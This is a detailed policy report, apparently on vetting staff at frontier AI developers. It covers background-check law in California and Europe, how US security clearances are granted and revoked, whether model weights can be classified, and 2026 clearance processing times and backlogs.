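| Copy when the company refuses the applicant | The full report, before the refusal | Any of those public records that led to the refusal |
| Fair Chance Act, polygraph ban, private accounts | Apply | Apply |

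Section 1786.53 of the California Civil Code limits the public records in the table to records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court cases, tax liens and unpaid judgments. Applicants can waive their right to a copy by ticking a box, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes that the waiver has no effect if the company decides against them because of the record.

That list does not include the papers, patents, company registers and public social-media posts that can reveal foreign ties. An in-house counterintelligence analyst can read them, call former colleagues and write an assessment, and ICRAA does not require the company to give the applicant a copy. The company can still buy an ordinary report on court records and past jobs. The applicant would see that report but not the analyst's assessment.

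A rejected applicant might also obtain part of the analyst's internal assessment, or start a dispute over it, some weeks after the decision. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given job applicants a general right to ask large companies what personal information they hold about them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this can include inferences a company has drawn about someone. The Act has exceptions, including one for trade secrets, but none written for counterintelligence.

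Lyons is therefore right that the law prevents a company from hiring an outside firm to assess an applicant in secret, but it does not prevent companies from doing these assessments at all, as Lyons claims. The rules are hardest on a start-up with no investigators of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from government agencies and could do much of the work in-house.

In the same testimony, Lyons points out that no law requires foreign recruitment programmes to reveal whom they pay, so a US company may have no way to learn that a new employee draws a second salary from an institution linked to the Chinese military. This problem may be harder to solve than the previous one. The company can ask, and it can dismiss someone who lied, but a secret assessment would not reveal a payment that left no trace. Lyons proposes a public registry that would list organisations with foreign state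 support and cover key employees who belong to such programmes.

### The case for and against a federal override

Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. Just Security proposes suspending only the relevant state procedures, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. It also suggests that government agencies could keep the sensitive findings and send companies only a recommendation about access.

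Overriding ICRAA alone would not keep an outside firm's report from a suspected spy, because the FCRA would still require the company to give applicants the report before rejecting them based on it. Congress would have to amend the FCRA too. Overriding ICRAA would mainly affect people the company hires, who would lose their automatic right to a copy.

The case against an override is that secret files contain mistakes. A screening firm may confuse two researchers with the same name, or treat an old joint paper as evidence of a current job. C4ISRNET reports that academics fear automated vetting will repeat the errors of the China Initiative, a programme under the first Trump administration. Prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. Those scientists could answer the charges in court, but a rejected applicant who never sees the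 screening report cannot correct it. If several developers use the same screening firm, one mistake could shut a researcher out of most of the leading companies.

California's legislature had similar concerns, and its findings at the start of ICRAA refer to fairness, impartiality and the individual's right to privacy (*2010 California Code*, 2010). Lyons also insists that the response should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, who are often its first victims. But people rejected because of their ancestry will find that much harder to prove if the company doesn't have to show them its evidence.

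The FCRA contains two compromises that Congress could adapt. In misconduct cases, an employer must give the employee a summary but can protect its sources. In national security cases, a senior official must justify the delay in writing, and the person receives a redacted report once the investigation ends. A law for a few hundred jobs involving model weights could combine them by requiring consent and a summary of the main facts, while letting the company withhold its methods and its analyst's reasoning. This would protect applicants better than a full override and address Lyons's strongest objection. A blanket exemption for technology companies would take rights away from far more people, most of whom will never have access to a model's weights.

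### Staff in London and elsewhere in Europe

Several developers have staff in London, Paris and other European cities, where data-protection law applies to the checks a company runs itself as well as the reports it buys. The company must have a lawful reason to collect each kind of information and must not collect more than it needs. Consent is a weak reason, because someone who wants a job cannot easily refuse. Most employers therefore rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the applicant's privacy.

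British employers can ask for a basic criminal record check for any job. It shows only "unspent" convictions, those the law does not yet treat as lapsed. More detailed checks are available only for listed kinds of work, which do not include ordinary AI research. In the EU, an employer needs authority in EU or national law to process criminal records, so the rules may differ between France and Germany. French law also requires any information an employer requests to have a direct and necessary connection with the job.

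Applicants in the UK and the EU can ask for a copy of their personal data and should normally receive it within a month. This right would undermine the Californian solution of keeping the sensitive assessment in-house. UK law has exemptions for national security, crime prevention and confidential references, but a company generally has to justify each use. EU law restricts hiring decisions made entirely by software, while the UK relaxed its equivalent rule in 2025. A developer that wants one procedure for all its offices will probably have to design it around European rules on data and California's rules on timing.

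### An applicant for a weight custodian's job in San Francisco

Suppose a developer wants to hire an engineer in San Francisco who will have direct access to model weights.

**Before an offer,** the company can ask about education, past employers, publications, outside income, shareholdings and funding from foreign governments. It should ask every applicant for the same job the same questions. Its own analyst can check the answers against open sources. The company must tell applicants what categories of personal information it collects and why, but ICRAA does not require a separate notice for these checks. Medical questions and questions about convictions must wait until after an offer.

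When the company makes a conditional offer, it sends its federal and California background-check notices as separate documents, with a consent form and a box for requesting a copy of the report. It can send them together. CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports* says a federal appeals court has allowed the federal notice to arrive with other hiring papers if it is a separate document. If the company wants a credit report, it adds a notice that names the trade-secret exception. The screening firm can then search court records, confirm past jobs and interview referees.

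If the report arrives on a Monday, the company has until Thursday to send a copy to an engineer who asked for one. If the report is clean, the legal steps add almost no time beyond preparing the forms.

Suppose the report shows a three-year-old conviction for stealing a former employer's source code. The company assesses how that offence relates to the job, sends its preliminary decision with a copy of the report, and waits at least five business days. A dispute over the record's accuracy can add another five. If the conviction were ten years old, the screening firm would normally have to leave it out of the report, and San Francisco's ordinance would bar the company from considering most convictions of that age.

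The analyst might instead find a paid post at a foreign university that the engineer failed to mention. Because the company found this itself, the FCRA does not require it to give advance notice of a refusal. The company should still ask for an explanation first, and it can withdraw the offer if the engineer lied.

The company cannot at any stage of vetting give the applicant a polygraph test, demand passwords, consider sealed convictions or search federal law-enforcement databases. It also cannot make the applicant's relatives abroad or a foreign bank answer its questions.

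The notices and waiting periods add one to two weeks even in a disputed case, while the screening firm may need three weeks just to finish its interviews. Notice rules are therefore unlikely to prevent a developer from vetting its staff by 2028.

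## How a US security clearance is granted

A security clearance investigation can draw on more records than a private background check can, including financial and some medical records that applicants agree to release. But the government decides who qualifies, and it considers only people who need access to classified information for government work. Few staff at a frontier AI developer meet that condition, because the model weights they work on are not normally classified.

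### Clearing the company

Suppose a San Francisco developer wins a contract to adapt a model for a classified network at the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). It wants to assign one of its engineers to the project. She is a US citizen with a doctorate from Zurich and a brother-in-law in Shenzhen, and she stopped using cannabis last year.

An agency has to establish that an employee needs access to classified information before it starts the clearance process. Her company can't put her forward just because a government investigation would be useful. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) bars officials from processing clearances merely to build up a pool of cleared employees, to prepare for unspecified classified work, or to decide whether a contractor's employee is fit for a job. If a developer asked the department to clear its researchers as a vetting service,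 all three prohibitions would apply.

The developer also needs a facility clearance, which an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor. Only a company organised under US law can hold one, so Google could obtain it through an American company but not through Google DeepMind's British company. The top executive, the security officer and the official who runs the insider-threat programme each need a personal clearance. If the company will keep classified material on its own premises, the government must also approve how the material will be stored.

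Officials then examine who could influence the company from abroad. On a standard form, the company discloses foreign holders of 5 percent or more of any class of shares, directors who aren't US citizens, foreign loans and income from foreign customers. Foreign money doesn't automatically disqualify a company. If a foreign shareholder has no right to appoint a director, a board resolution that excludes it from classified work may be enough. If the shareholder has a board seat, the company usually needs a formal security agreement and outside directors whom the government approves. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens. This review can be laborious for frontier developers because they raise money around the world. SoftBank of Japan is a major shareholder in OpenAI, for example, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested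 in Anthropic.

A large company can simplify the clearance process by putting its government work in a subsidiary, getting the subsidiary cleared and formally excluding the parent from classified information. But this leaves the main research laboratory, and most of the people who handle model weights, outside the clearance system.

### From the questionnaire to an interim decision

Once a sponsor and a facility clearance are in place, the engineer fills in the SF-86, which covers the past ten years of addresses, jobs and schooling. She also gives fingerprints. Walsh and colleagues point out that the investigation cannot begin until the government has received and processed them.

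The agency may grant her an interim clearance after the first database checks. A refusal does not count against her in the final decision. Her form shows a relative in China and recent drug use, so a cautious agency would probably wait. Interim clearances are most useful for people with simple histories, and AI researchers who have studied or have family abroad are less likely to benefit.

### Investigation and interview

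The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. Its investigator checks the engineer's answers against records and may speak to former managers, neighbours and friends. The investigator also interviews her about anything inconsistent or incomplete. The interview will probably cover how often she speaks to her brother-in-law, what he does for a living, who paid for her doctorate and when she last used cannabis.

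An adjudicator, not the investigator, reviews the file and decides the case using the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a government-wide rule from 2017.

| Guideline | What adjudicators look for |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage, terrorism or overthrowing the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, property or business interests abroad that someone could exploit |
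| C. Foreign preference | Acts that put another country's interests first |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Crimes, or conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the form, refusing to cooperate, breaking rules |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving, drinking at work |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use, misuse of prescriptions |
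| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, whether or not a court convicted the person |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaks or carelessness, including with an employer's trade secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign governments or organisations that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access, copying or tampering |

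Guidelines K and M are the most relevant to the risk of weight theft, but they mostly address past conduct. Adjudicators applying them would catch an engineer who left a record of taking source code from a previous employer, though they would have little basis for identifying someone who has never stolen anything before.

Each guideline also lists facts that can reduce the concern, and the adjudicator weighs the person's life as a whole. The engineer's cannabis use is a problem even though California permits it, because federal standards apply. It becomes less serious if she disclosed it, has stopped and signs a statement that she won't start again. The concern about her brother-in-law is harder to reduce because she can't change who he is. But she can show that they rarely speak, that he has no ties to the Chinese state, and that her home, savings and close family are in the United States.

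These standards affect which staff developers can put forward for clearance. In a report on bringing outside experts into government during AI crises, the research institute LawAI warns that drug rules may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley. It suggests reviewing past drug use over a shorter period, or granting more waivers to specialists who pose little risk.

Officials grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a standard the Supreme Court quotes in an opinion published by FindLaw. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. The court called the decision an attempt to predict applicants' behaviour rather than a judgment of their character, and quoted an earlier ruling that called it "an inexact science at best". An honest engineer can therefore be refused a clearance because of where her relatives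 live.

If the applicant receives a clearance, the agency enrols her in continuous vetting. Automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and agency-specific information. She must also report certain changes in her life and worrying behaviour by others.

### Levels of access

The engineer can see classified information at her clearance level only if she has also signed a secrecy agreement and needs that particular information for her work. The main kinds of approval differ in what they cover and how thoroughly the government investigates the applicant.

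| Approval | What it covers | How deep the inquiry goes |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security | Mostly records, with interviews where something needs explaining |
| Top Secret | Information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage | Interviews with the applicant and people who know them |
| Top Secret with compartmented access | Specific intelligence material within controlled compartments | The Top Secret inquiry, further approval and, at some agencies, a polygraph |
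| Energy Department L | Nuclear weapons data at the Confidential level, ordinary Secret information and some nuclear material | Similar to Secret |
| Energy Department Q | More sensitive nuclear weapons data, ordinary Top Secret information and the most sensitive nuclear material | Similar to Top Secret |

A counterintelligence polygraph covers spying, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, while a full-scope polygraph also covers crime, drug use and lying on the security clearance form.

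The Energy Department's two levels could matter to staff who test whether a model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon. A Top Secret clearance from another agency does not by itself grant a Q clearance, but it should spare the applicant a second full investigation. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's investigations and decisions, a principle called reciprocity. But the receiving agency may have extra requirements, such as a polygraph or medical examination, and Walsh and colleagues add that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects.

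Reciprocity is less useful to a developer that hires former intelligence officers. At the Department of Energy, a person whose clearance ended for administrative reasons can usually have it restored within 24 months if the last investigation is less than seven years old and a recent drug test is clean. But the new job must still involve classified work, so joining a developer to protect its commercial weights isn't enough to keep a former CIA officer's clearance active.

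### Why a company's weights are not normally classified

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the main rules for classification. According to the text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, information must meet four conditions:

1. An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it or controls it.
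3. It falls into one of eight listed categories.
4. Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe.

An unreleased frontier model could easily meet conditions 3 and 4. The categories include cryptology and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and a model that can break into protected networks would be dangerous if hostile actors obtained it.

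Condition 2 is the obstacle, because a company that trains a model with its own money and staff owns the weights and did not produce them for the government. An agency might argue that it controls the weights in some sense, since the order doesn't define "control". But if the power to regulate something counted as control, agencies could classify much of American industry's technical knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy more narrowly, as protecting "government-held information".

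Other parts of the order favour leaving the weights unclassified. Officials must not classify information to restrain competition, nor classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified.

Even if an agency got past these limits, the engineer would have to need the information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". Adapting a model for the Department of War meets that test, but guarding the developer's commercial weights does not, because that is work for the company, even if a foreign government might want to steal them.

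### Ways to bring developers' staff within the system

**A classified contract** is the simplest route because the government can then specify what it needs and who will work on it. If an engineer trains a copy of the company's model on secret intelligence reports, that copy may contain classified information, and everyone with access to it needs a clearance. The original model, which the company trained before the contract, stays unclassified, so the staff who maintain it need no clearance, even though a thief who copied it would get most of the same capabilities.

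OpenAI already employs cleared staff for this kind of work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government use its models and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be involved. Google and Anthropic have also supplied models for classified networks, which normally requires cleared people at the developer or a partner company. Such teams can be a small part of a developer's workforce, and the people guarding its main weights may not have clearances even if staff on a government project do.

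Government testing of AI models could require a few more staff at AI developers to hold clearances. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to share the results with developers as appropriate. A developer would need cleared staff to receive classified results, but it wouldn't need to clear the whole team that built the model.

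Nuclear weapons information is a special case because, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some of it is secret as soon as anyone creates it, even a private researcher using public sources. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, suggest that this rule might apply to model weights if people could extract such information from them. If a model is closed and its developer can block dangerous answers, they think the rule might apply only to the outputs.

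No one has tested that argument in court against a frontier model, and it would be a roundabout reason to vet thousands of staff. If a court accepted it, the developer might have to move the weights out of ordinary commercial data centres and keep them from uncleared employees, and it could hardly keep offering the model to the public in the meantime.

A new rule could deal with AI directly. The president can amend the classification order without Congress, but using it to take control of information that a company developed privately would invite a legal challenge. Congress could pass a law that classifies certain model weights, or one that requires government vetting for access to them without classifying them. The second approach has a precedent in some government "public trust" jobs, which involve no classified information but still require vetting because misconduct could do serious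 harm.

Courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, so a new law against sharing research methods would face a stronger free-speech challenge than one about copying weights, which people don't use to explain ideas to each other. Vetting a short list of people with access to the weights would also raise fewer problems than classifying a whole field of research.

Current federal policy is voluntary. The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), mentions help with vetting but does not require developers' staff to hold clearances. The June 2 order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

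In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It used export-control law, as the Harvard Law Review explains, and did not classify the weights. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats the directive as part of a shift in which decisions about who may use frontier models move from open politics to national security. A clearance requirement for developers' staff would extend that shift to decisions about who may build the models.

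### The power to take a clearance away

A clearance requirement would give the government a say in who works at a frontier developer, and courts have been reluctant to review how it uses that kind of power. The leading case concerns Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base in Washington state. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy could not reassign him there, and he lost his job.

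In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not decide whether the Navy had been right to deny an employee a security clearance. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures and whether a transfer was feasible. The court also wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance".

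A developer could put its engineers in a similar position by moving all its frontier research into an area open only to cleared staff. An engineer who lost her clearance would then have no comparable job to move to, and the company could not overrule the government even if it wanted to keep her.

Lawyers still disagree about how far *Egan* goes. Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) argues that the case was about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that officials have since cited it to support claims of much broader presidential power. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes the resulting confusion over whether courts can review a denial that allegedly involved discrimination or violated someone's rights. According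 to the *Yale Law Journal* essay *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, the influential federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has never agreed to consider a challenge to the merits of an individual decision, although several of its judges have been open to rethinking or clarifying the doctrine.

A president can also use clearances against political opponents and the companies that employ them. Chris Krebs led the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 and refused to support President Trump's false claim that Joe Biden had stolen that year's election. On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance and, pending a review, to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked (White House, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*). Trump accused Krebs of censoring conservative views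 but did not accuse anyone else at SentinelOne of mishandling secrets.

Trump issued a similar order that day about Miles Taylor, another former official. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025) says the order suspended clearances held by people at organisations associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania.

SentinelOne had fewer than ten other employees with clearances, The Record reported, so the order directly affected only a small part of its workforce. Krebs still resigned, saying the fight was his, not the company's. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) found that most of the industry stayed quiet about the order. At a developer where everyone who handled model weights needed a clearance, a similar order could stop work on its most important models. Its executives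 would have a strong reason to avoid hiring a critic of the president or publishing research that embarrassed the government.

An agency can also pressure a company by ending its classified contract, because cleared staff who no longer need classified information lose their access. In NSPM-11, the White House tells national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The government therefore already has some leverage, but a developer can operate more easily without a contract than without access to its own models.

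### What an appeal can fix

Most clearance revocations do not come from a presidential order, and contractors' employees have some protection. That protection stems partly from the case of William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his job at a defence contractor after the Navy revoked his clearance. The government relied partly on statements from people whom Greene could not question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised that procedure. President Eisenhower responded the following year with an order that gave contractors' employees a right to a hearing in most cases.

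A defence contractor's employee who faces denial of a clearance normally receives written reasons and can reply. The employee can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer, question witnesses and appeal a loss to a board. The Energy Department has its own hearings and appeals. Its personnel security order allows discipline for anyone who uses the vetting process to retaliate against people for exercising their constitutional rights.

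These procedures can correct a false record or a poor judgement about one person. For instance, the engineer could prove that an investigator had confused her brother-in-law with a Chinese official of the same name. Her chances would be worse if the facts were correct and she disputed only how much risk they posed, because any doubt counts against her.

The protections also have gaps. An agency can suspend someone's access before a hearing, and a company may need to replace the employee before the case ends. An agency head can withhold parts of the process by certifying that providing them would harm national security, and intelligence agencies have separate procedures for compartmented access. A hearing about one employee does not restore a cancelled contract.

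Courts have recently shown some willingness to step in when a president bypasses the normal process. In March 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of a list of people through the White House's *Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information from Specified Individuals* (2025), which also told agencies to inform those people's private employers. Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the list who often represents government whistleblowers, sued, and in December 2025 a federal trial judge issued a preliminary order blocking the revocation of his clearance. If the staff who safeguard a frontier developer's model weights lost their clearances for those nine months, the developer would have had to replace them long before the judge ruled.

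## Clearance queues and processing times

A developer that has found a sponsor still has to wait for its staff to be cleared. In September 2026 DCSA told contractors that a first Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, this included 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A first Secret clearance took 197 days.

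A few months earlier, the government had announced its fastest investigations in more than a decade, with Top Secret cases taking 57 days. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things.

### Why the figures range from 57 to 243 days

The 57-day figure comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting reform. It covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, a method Congress established in 2004. It is also an end-of-quarter figure. The Council's next report gave 90 days for the same quarter, probably because that figure averages all three months.

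| Time | Whose cases | Steps covered | Cases counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 days | All DCSA customers, highest tier | Investigation | Fastest 90% | End of March 2026 |
| 82 days | All DCSA customers, highest tier | Investigation | All | April–June 2026 |
| 146 days | Whole government, highest tier | Start to decision | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 (projected) |
| 227 days | Contractors, Top Secret | Start to decision | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 |
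| 243 days | Contractors, Top Secret | Start to decision | All | Reported September 2026 |

The highest tier includes Top Secret clearances and some sensitive public-trust jobs. The 227-day figure is from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). DCSA started counting the slowest cases between the last two rows, so the 16-day increase is not a reliable measure of how much contractors' waits changed. For April to June 2026, the average investigation in the highest tier took 67 days by the old method and 82 by the new one.

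Contractors also wait longer than the government-wide average, partly because that average includes a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs points out. Staff at a frontier developer would apply as contractors, so the contractor figure of 243 days is the best available guide to their wait.

The average of 243 days may be a poor guide to how long a particular applicant will wait. DCSA doesn't publish the spread, so it's possible that most people wait about eight months, or that many wait five months and a few wait two years. Cases involving foreign ties, drug use or money problems can take far longer than average, and a developer that employs many researchers from abroad will probably have more of these cases than a typical defence contractor.

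The government's target for the highest tier is 75 days from start to decision, including 45 for the investigation. The contractors' average is more than three times the 75-day target.

About 80 percent of workers going through vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, before the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies had recently responded to the council's request for data. In federal agencies that supplied data for April to June 2026, a preliminary decision in the highest tier took 24 days on average. For a contractor's employee, the nearest equivalent to a preliminary decision is an interim clearance.

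### How a queue forms

A queue grows whenever DCSA receives more cases than it can finish, even if the daily difference is small. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the inventory of open investigations rose from about 101,000 to 121,000, an average of about 220 more new cases than completed ones each day.

The new cases had several sources. The armed forces and other agencies sent more requests, some for seasonal hiring and some because they had moved existing jobs to a higher tier. Demand from contractors had also been high since February. Continuous vetting, which was meant to replace routine reinvestigations, produced more alerts that needed a human investigator. These follow-up cases tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, and added work to the queue that new applicants wait in.

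The supplement puts the June inventory at more than 152,000, about 31,000 higher than the main report does. Neither document explains the gap, but the main report may leave out most follow-up cases, which would account for nearly all of it.

DCSA can't expand its capacity as quickly as demand can rise, because new investigators need vetting and training too. Interviews take up much of investigators' time. They may need several attempts to reach a former manager who has changed jobs or a neighbour who has moved, while a database check can take seconds. Top Secret cases rely more on interviews, which helps explain why their investigations average 97 days for contractors, compared with 59 for Secret cases.

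DCSA is trying to automate some of the work. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a person. Some tasks may well take hours now, but in the September figures the whole investigation still took more than three months for contractors' applicants.

Mistakes on applications also cause delays. Investigating agencies rejected 2.9 percent of submissions in April to June 2026, often because fingerprints were missing or forms were incomplete, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. Spread over all applicants, that is less than half a day each. Avoiding these mistakes would save a few applicants nearly two weeks but would do little to shorten the average wait.

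### From investigation to adjudication

For contractors, the longest wait has moved from investigation to adjudication. In late 2024, about 35,000 contractor cases were awaiting investigation and 2,000 were awaiting adjudication. By February 21, 2026, 13,500 were awaiting investigation and 12,200 were awaiting adjudication, according to slides in ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, is the part of the National Archives that oversees the rules for classified information.

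Donna McLeod, a DCSA official, told the committee that the agency had caused the new backlog by clearing the old one. Investigators finished thousands of delayed cases in a short time and sent them to adjudicators, who couldn't decide them as quickly.

In early 2024, contractor cases unaffected by a computer fault took about 20 days to adjudicate, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024). The September 2026 average for Top Secret cases was 126 days. The 2024 figure leaves out the slowest cases, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

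McLeod said in March that staff were quickly closing new cases that raised no concerns, and expected adjudication times to improve significantly by the next quarter. Adjudication times were still long in September, perhaps partly because each old case adds its whole wait to the average when an adjudicator closes it. Closing easy cases first also does little for applicants with complicated histories, who wait while newer, simpler cases go ahead.

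The government has automated some adjudication through a service called eVetting, which applies approved rules to cases with few or no concerns. It produced more than 102,000 favourable decisions in 2025, saving an estimated 41 days each. But the published rules cover Secret clearances and moderate-risk public-trust jobs, so they would not directly help a researcher who needs a Top Secret clearance.

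### Little's law

A simple formula connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it. Little's law, named after the operations researcher John Little, holds that in a steady queue:

**cases in progress = completion rate × average time in progress**

DCSA handled about 142,000 initial investigations in the highest tier in the year to March 2026, or about 389 a day. If they take 82 days on average, about 32,000 are open at any time. To reach the 45-day target at the same completion rate, DCSA would have to cut that number to about 17,500. It could do so by temporarily completing more cases than it receives, until the queue had shrunk by about 14,400.

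The formula works only if the inventory, daily rate and average time all describe the same cases. The rate of 389 a day excludes Secret-level and other cases, which make up most of the June inventory of 121,000. Dividing the whole inventory by 389 would therefore overstate the time for a Top Secret investigation, at 311 days. Using the 67-day average for the fastest 90 percent would understate the number of cases in progress, at 26,000, because it leaves out the slow cases, which stay in the inventory for months.

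Estimating waiting times from the number of pending cases also requires the queue to be fairly steady over the period. In 2025 DCSA was finishing far more cases than it received, so one day's inventory would have given a poor estimate of how long people had waited.

### From 725,000 cases to 101,000 and up again

The inventory of unfinished investigations peaked at about 725,000 cases in 2018. Much of the problem had started in 2014, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then ran most investigations, ended its contracts with its largest supplier of investigators after a cyberattack on the company. OPM couldn't replace those investigators quickly, and unfinished cases piled up. In January 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programmes.

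Officials then reduced the number of routine reinvestigations and sent teams of investigators to areas with many open cases. By 2020 the inventory was down to roughly 200,000 cases. Executive Gov reported that the average Top Secret case took 135 days in the third quarter of that year, down from 305 days in 2019.

The improvement didn't last. The inventory rose to about 259,000 by September 2024, then fell to 101,000 by March 2026.

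| Date | Open investigations |
|---|---|
| 2018 peak | About 725,000 |
| September 2024 | 259,000 |
| March 2025 | 215,000 |
| September 2025 | 162,000 |
| December 2025 | 109,000 |
| March 2026 | 101,000 |
| June 2026 | 121,000 |

The Performance Accountability Council credits the recent fall to reforms at DCSA. The near halt in agencies' requests for routine reinvestigations can explain only a small part of the fall of more than 150,000, because agencies had requested only 7,716 in January to March 2025. Weaker demand probably helped too, since the Trump administration froze most civilian hiring in January 2025. If so, some of the improvement could disappear when agencies start hiring again.

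Contractors' waits have so far fallen less than the inventory of open investigations. That inventory shrank by almost half from March to December 2025. Over roughly the same period, the time for the fastest 90 percent of contractors' Top Secret clearances fell only from 241 days to 227. Reported times cover recently completed cases, so they can stay high while an agency clears a backlog of old ones. The government-wide average time rose to 220 days in July to September 2025, while the inventory was shrinking rapidly.

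The same delay occurs when new applications surge: the inventory rises first, and reported times get worse months later. A developer planning to clear its staff should therefore watch the inventory as well as the latest average. The inventory's rise in mid-2026 is a warning of longer waits.

### Unreliable figures and a late computer system

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 36 of 42 clearance timeliness statistics from April to June 2024 (86 percent) were inaccurate. A third of the 42 were off by at least 20 percent.

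Most of the errors came from the way DCSA calculated the fastest 90 percent. It was supposed to remove the tenth of cases with the longest total times, then average each stage over the remaining cases. Instead, it removed the slowest tenth separately at each stage. For example, a case might move quickly through investigation but then wait 200 days for adjudication. If its total time was not among the slowest tenth, those 200 days belonged in the adjudication average, but DCSA could leave them out while still counting the quick investigation. This made every stage look faster than it was. The General Services Administration's average for starting a case was calculated as 28 days when it should have been 36.

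DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, and it affected figures for 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government. The recovery in 2020 may therefore have been somewhat weaker than it looked. DCSA corrected the method starting in October 2024, which makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances took steadily longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, but the correction may account for some of the increase in the final year.

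Official processing times also excluded the 3 to 10 days that applicants typically spent completing the form and the 2 to 5 days needed to correct any mistakes. Officials planned to include this time from fiscal year 2026. A developer should allow for it whether or not the official figures do.

Better data and faster processing both depend partly on National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system the Pentagon has been developing since 2016 to replace older vetting systems. The Pentagon approved a new three-year plan for the project in November 2024 (Defense One, 2025). GAO has since recognised progress on scheduling, cost estimates and cybersecurity, but Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the agency still had concerns about the schedule.

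Because of the delay, officials still collect some processing times by hand, so government-wide totals arrive a quarter late. Agencies also ask people for forms and fingerprints the government already has, partly because their systems don't show what is on file. DCSA plans to use its new, simpler questionnaire for all kinds of vetting by September 2027. A more advanced version of continuous vetting, which depends on NBIS, is due in fiscal year 2028. Developers that start applying now will mostly go through the old system.

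### Approving the company and its rooms

The times above begin after a sponsor has put an employee forward. A company new to classified work also needs a facility clearance, and the government's quarterly reports give no average for this step because they cover only individuals' clearances. The company can't get a final facility clearance until the required executives have their own clearances. If those take the average time for contractors, that part alone would take six to eight months, although an interim approval could shorten the wait.

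The form on foreign ownership can also cause delay. Jane Dinkel, who represents contractors on the NISPPAC committee, said one question about agreements with foreign persons is so broad that it can take a company months to gather the answers. DCSA is writing a handbook to help newcomers avoid having their sponsorship packages rejected.

Events outside the vetting system can stop the process. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, DCSA resumed processing contractors' investigations and facility clearances only on November 3, and only for contractors supporting certain exempt activities, according to the agency's *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume* (2025).

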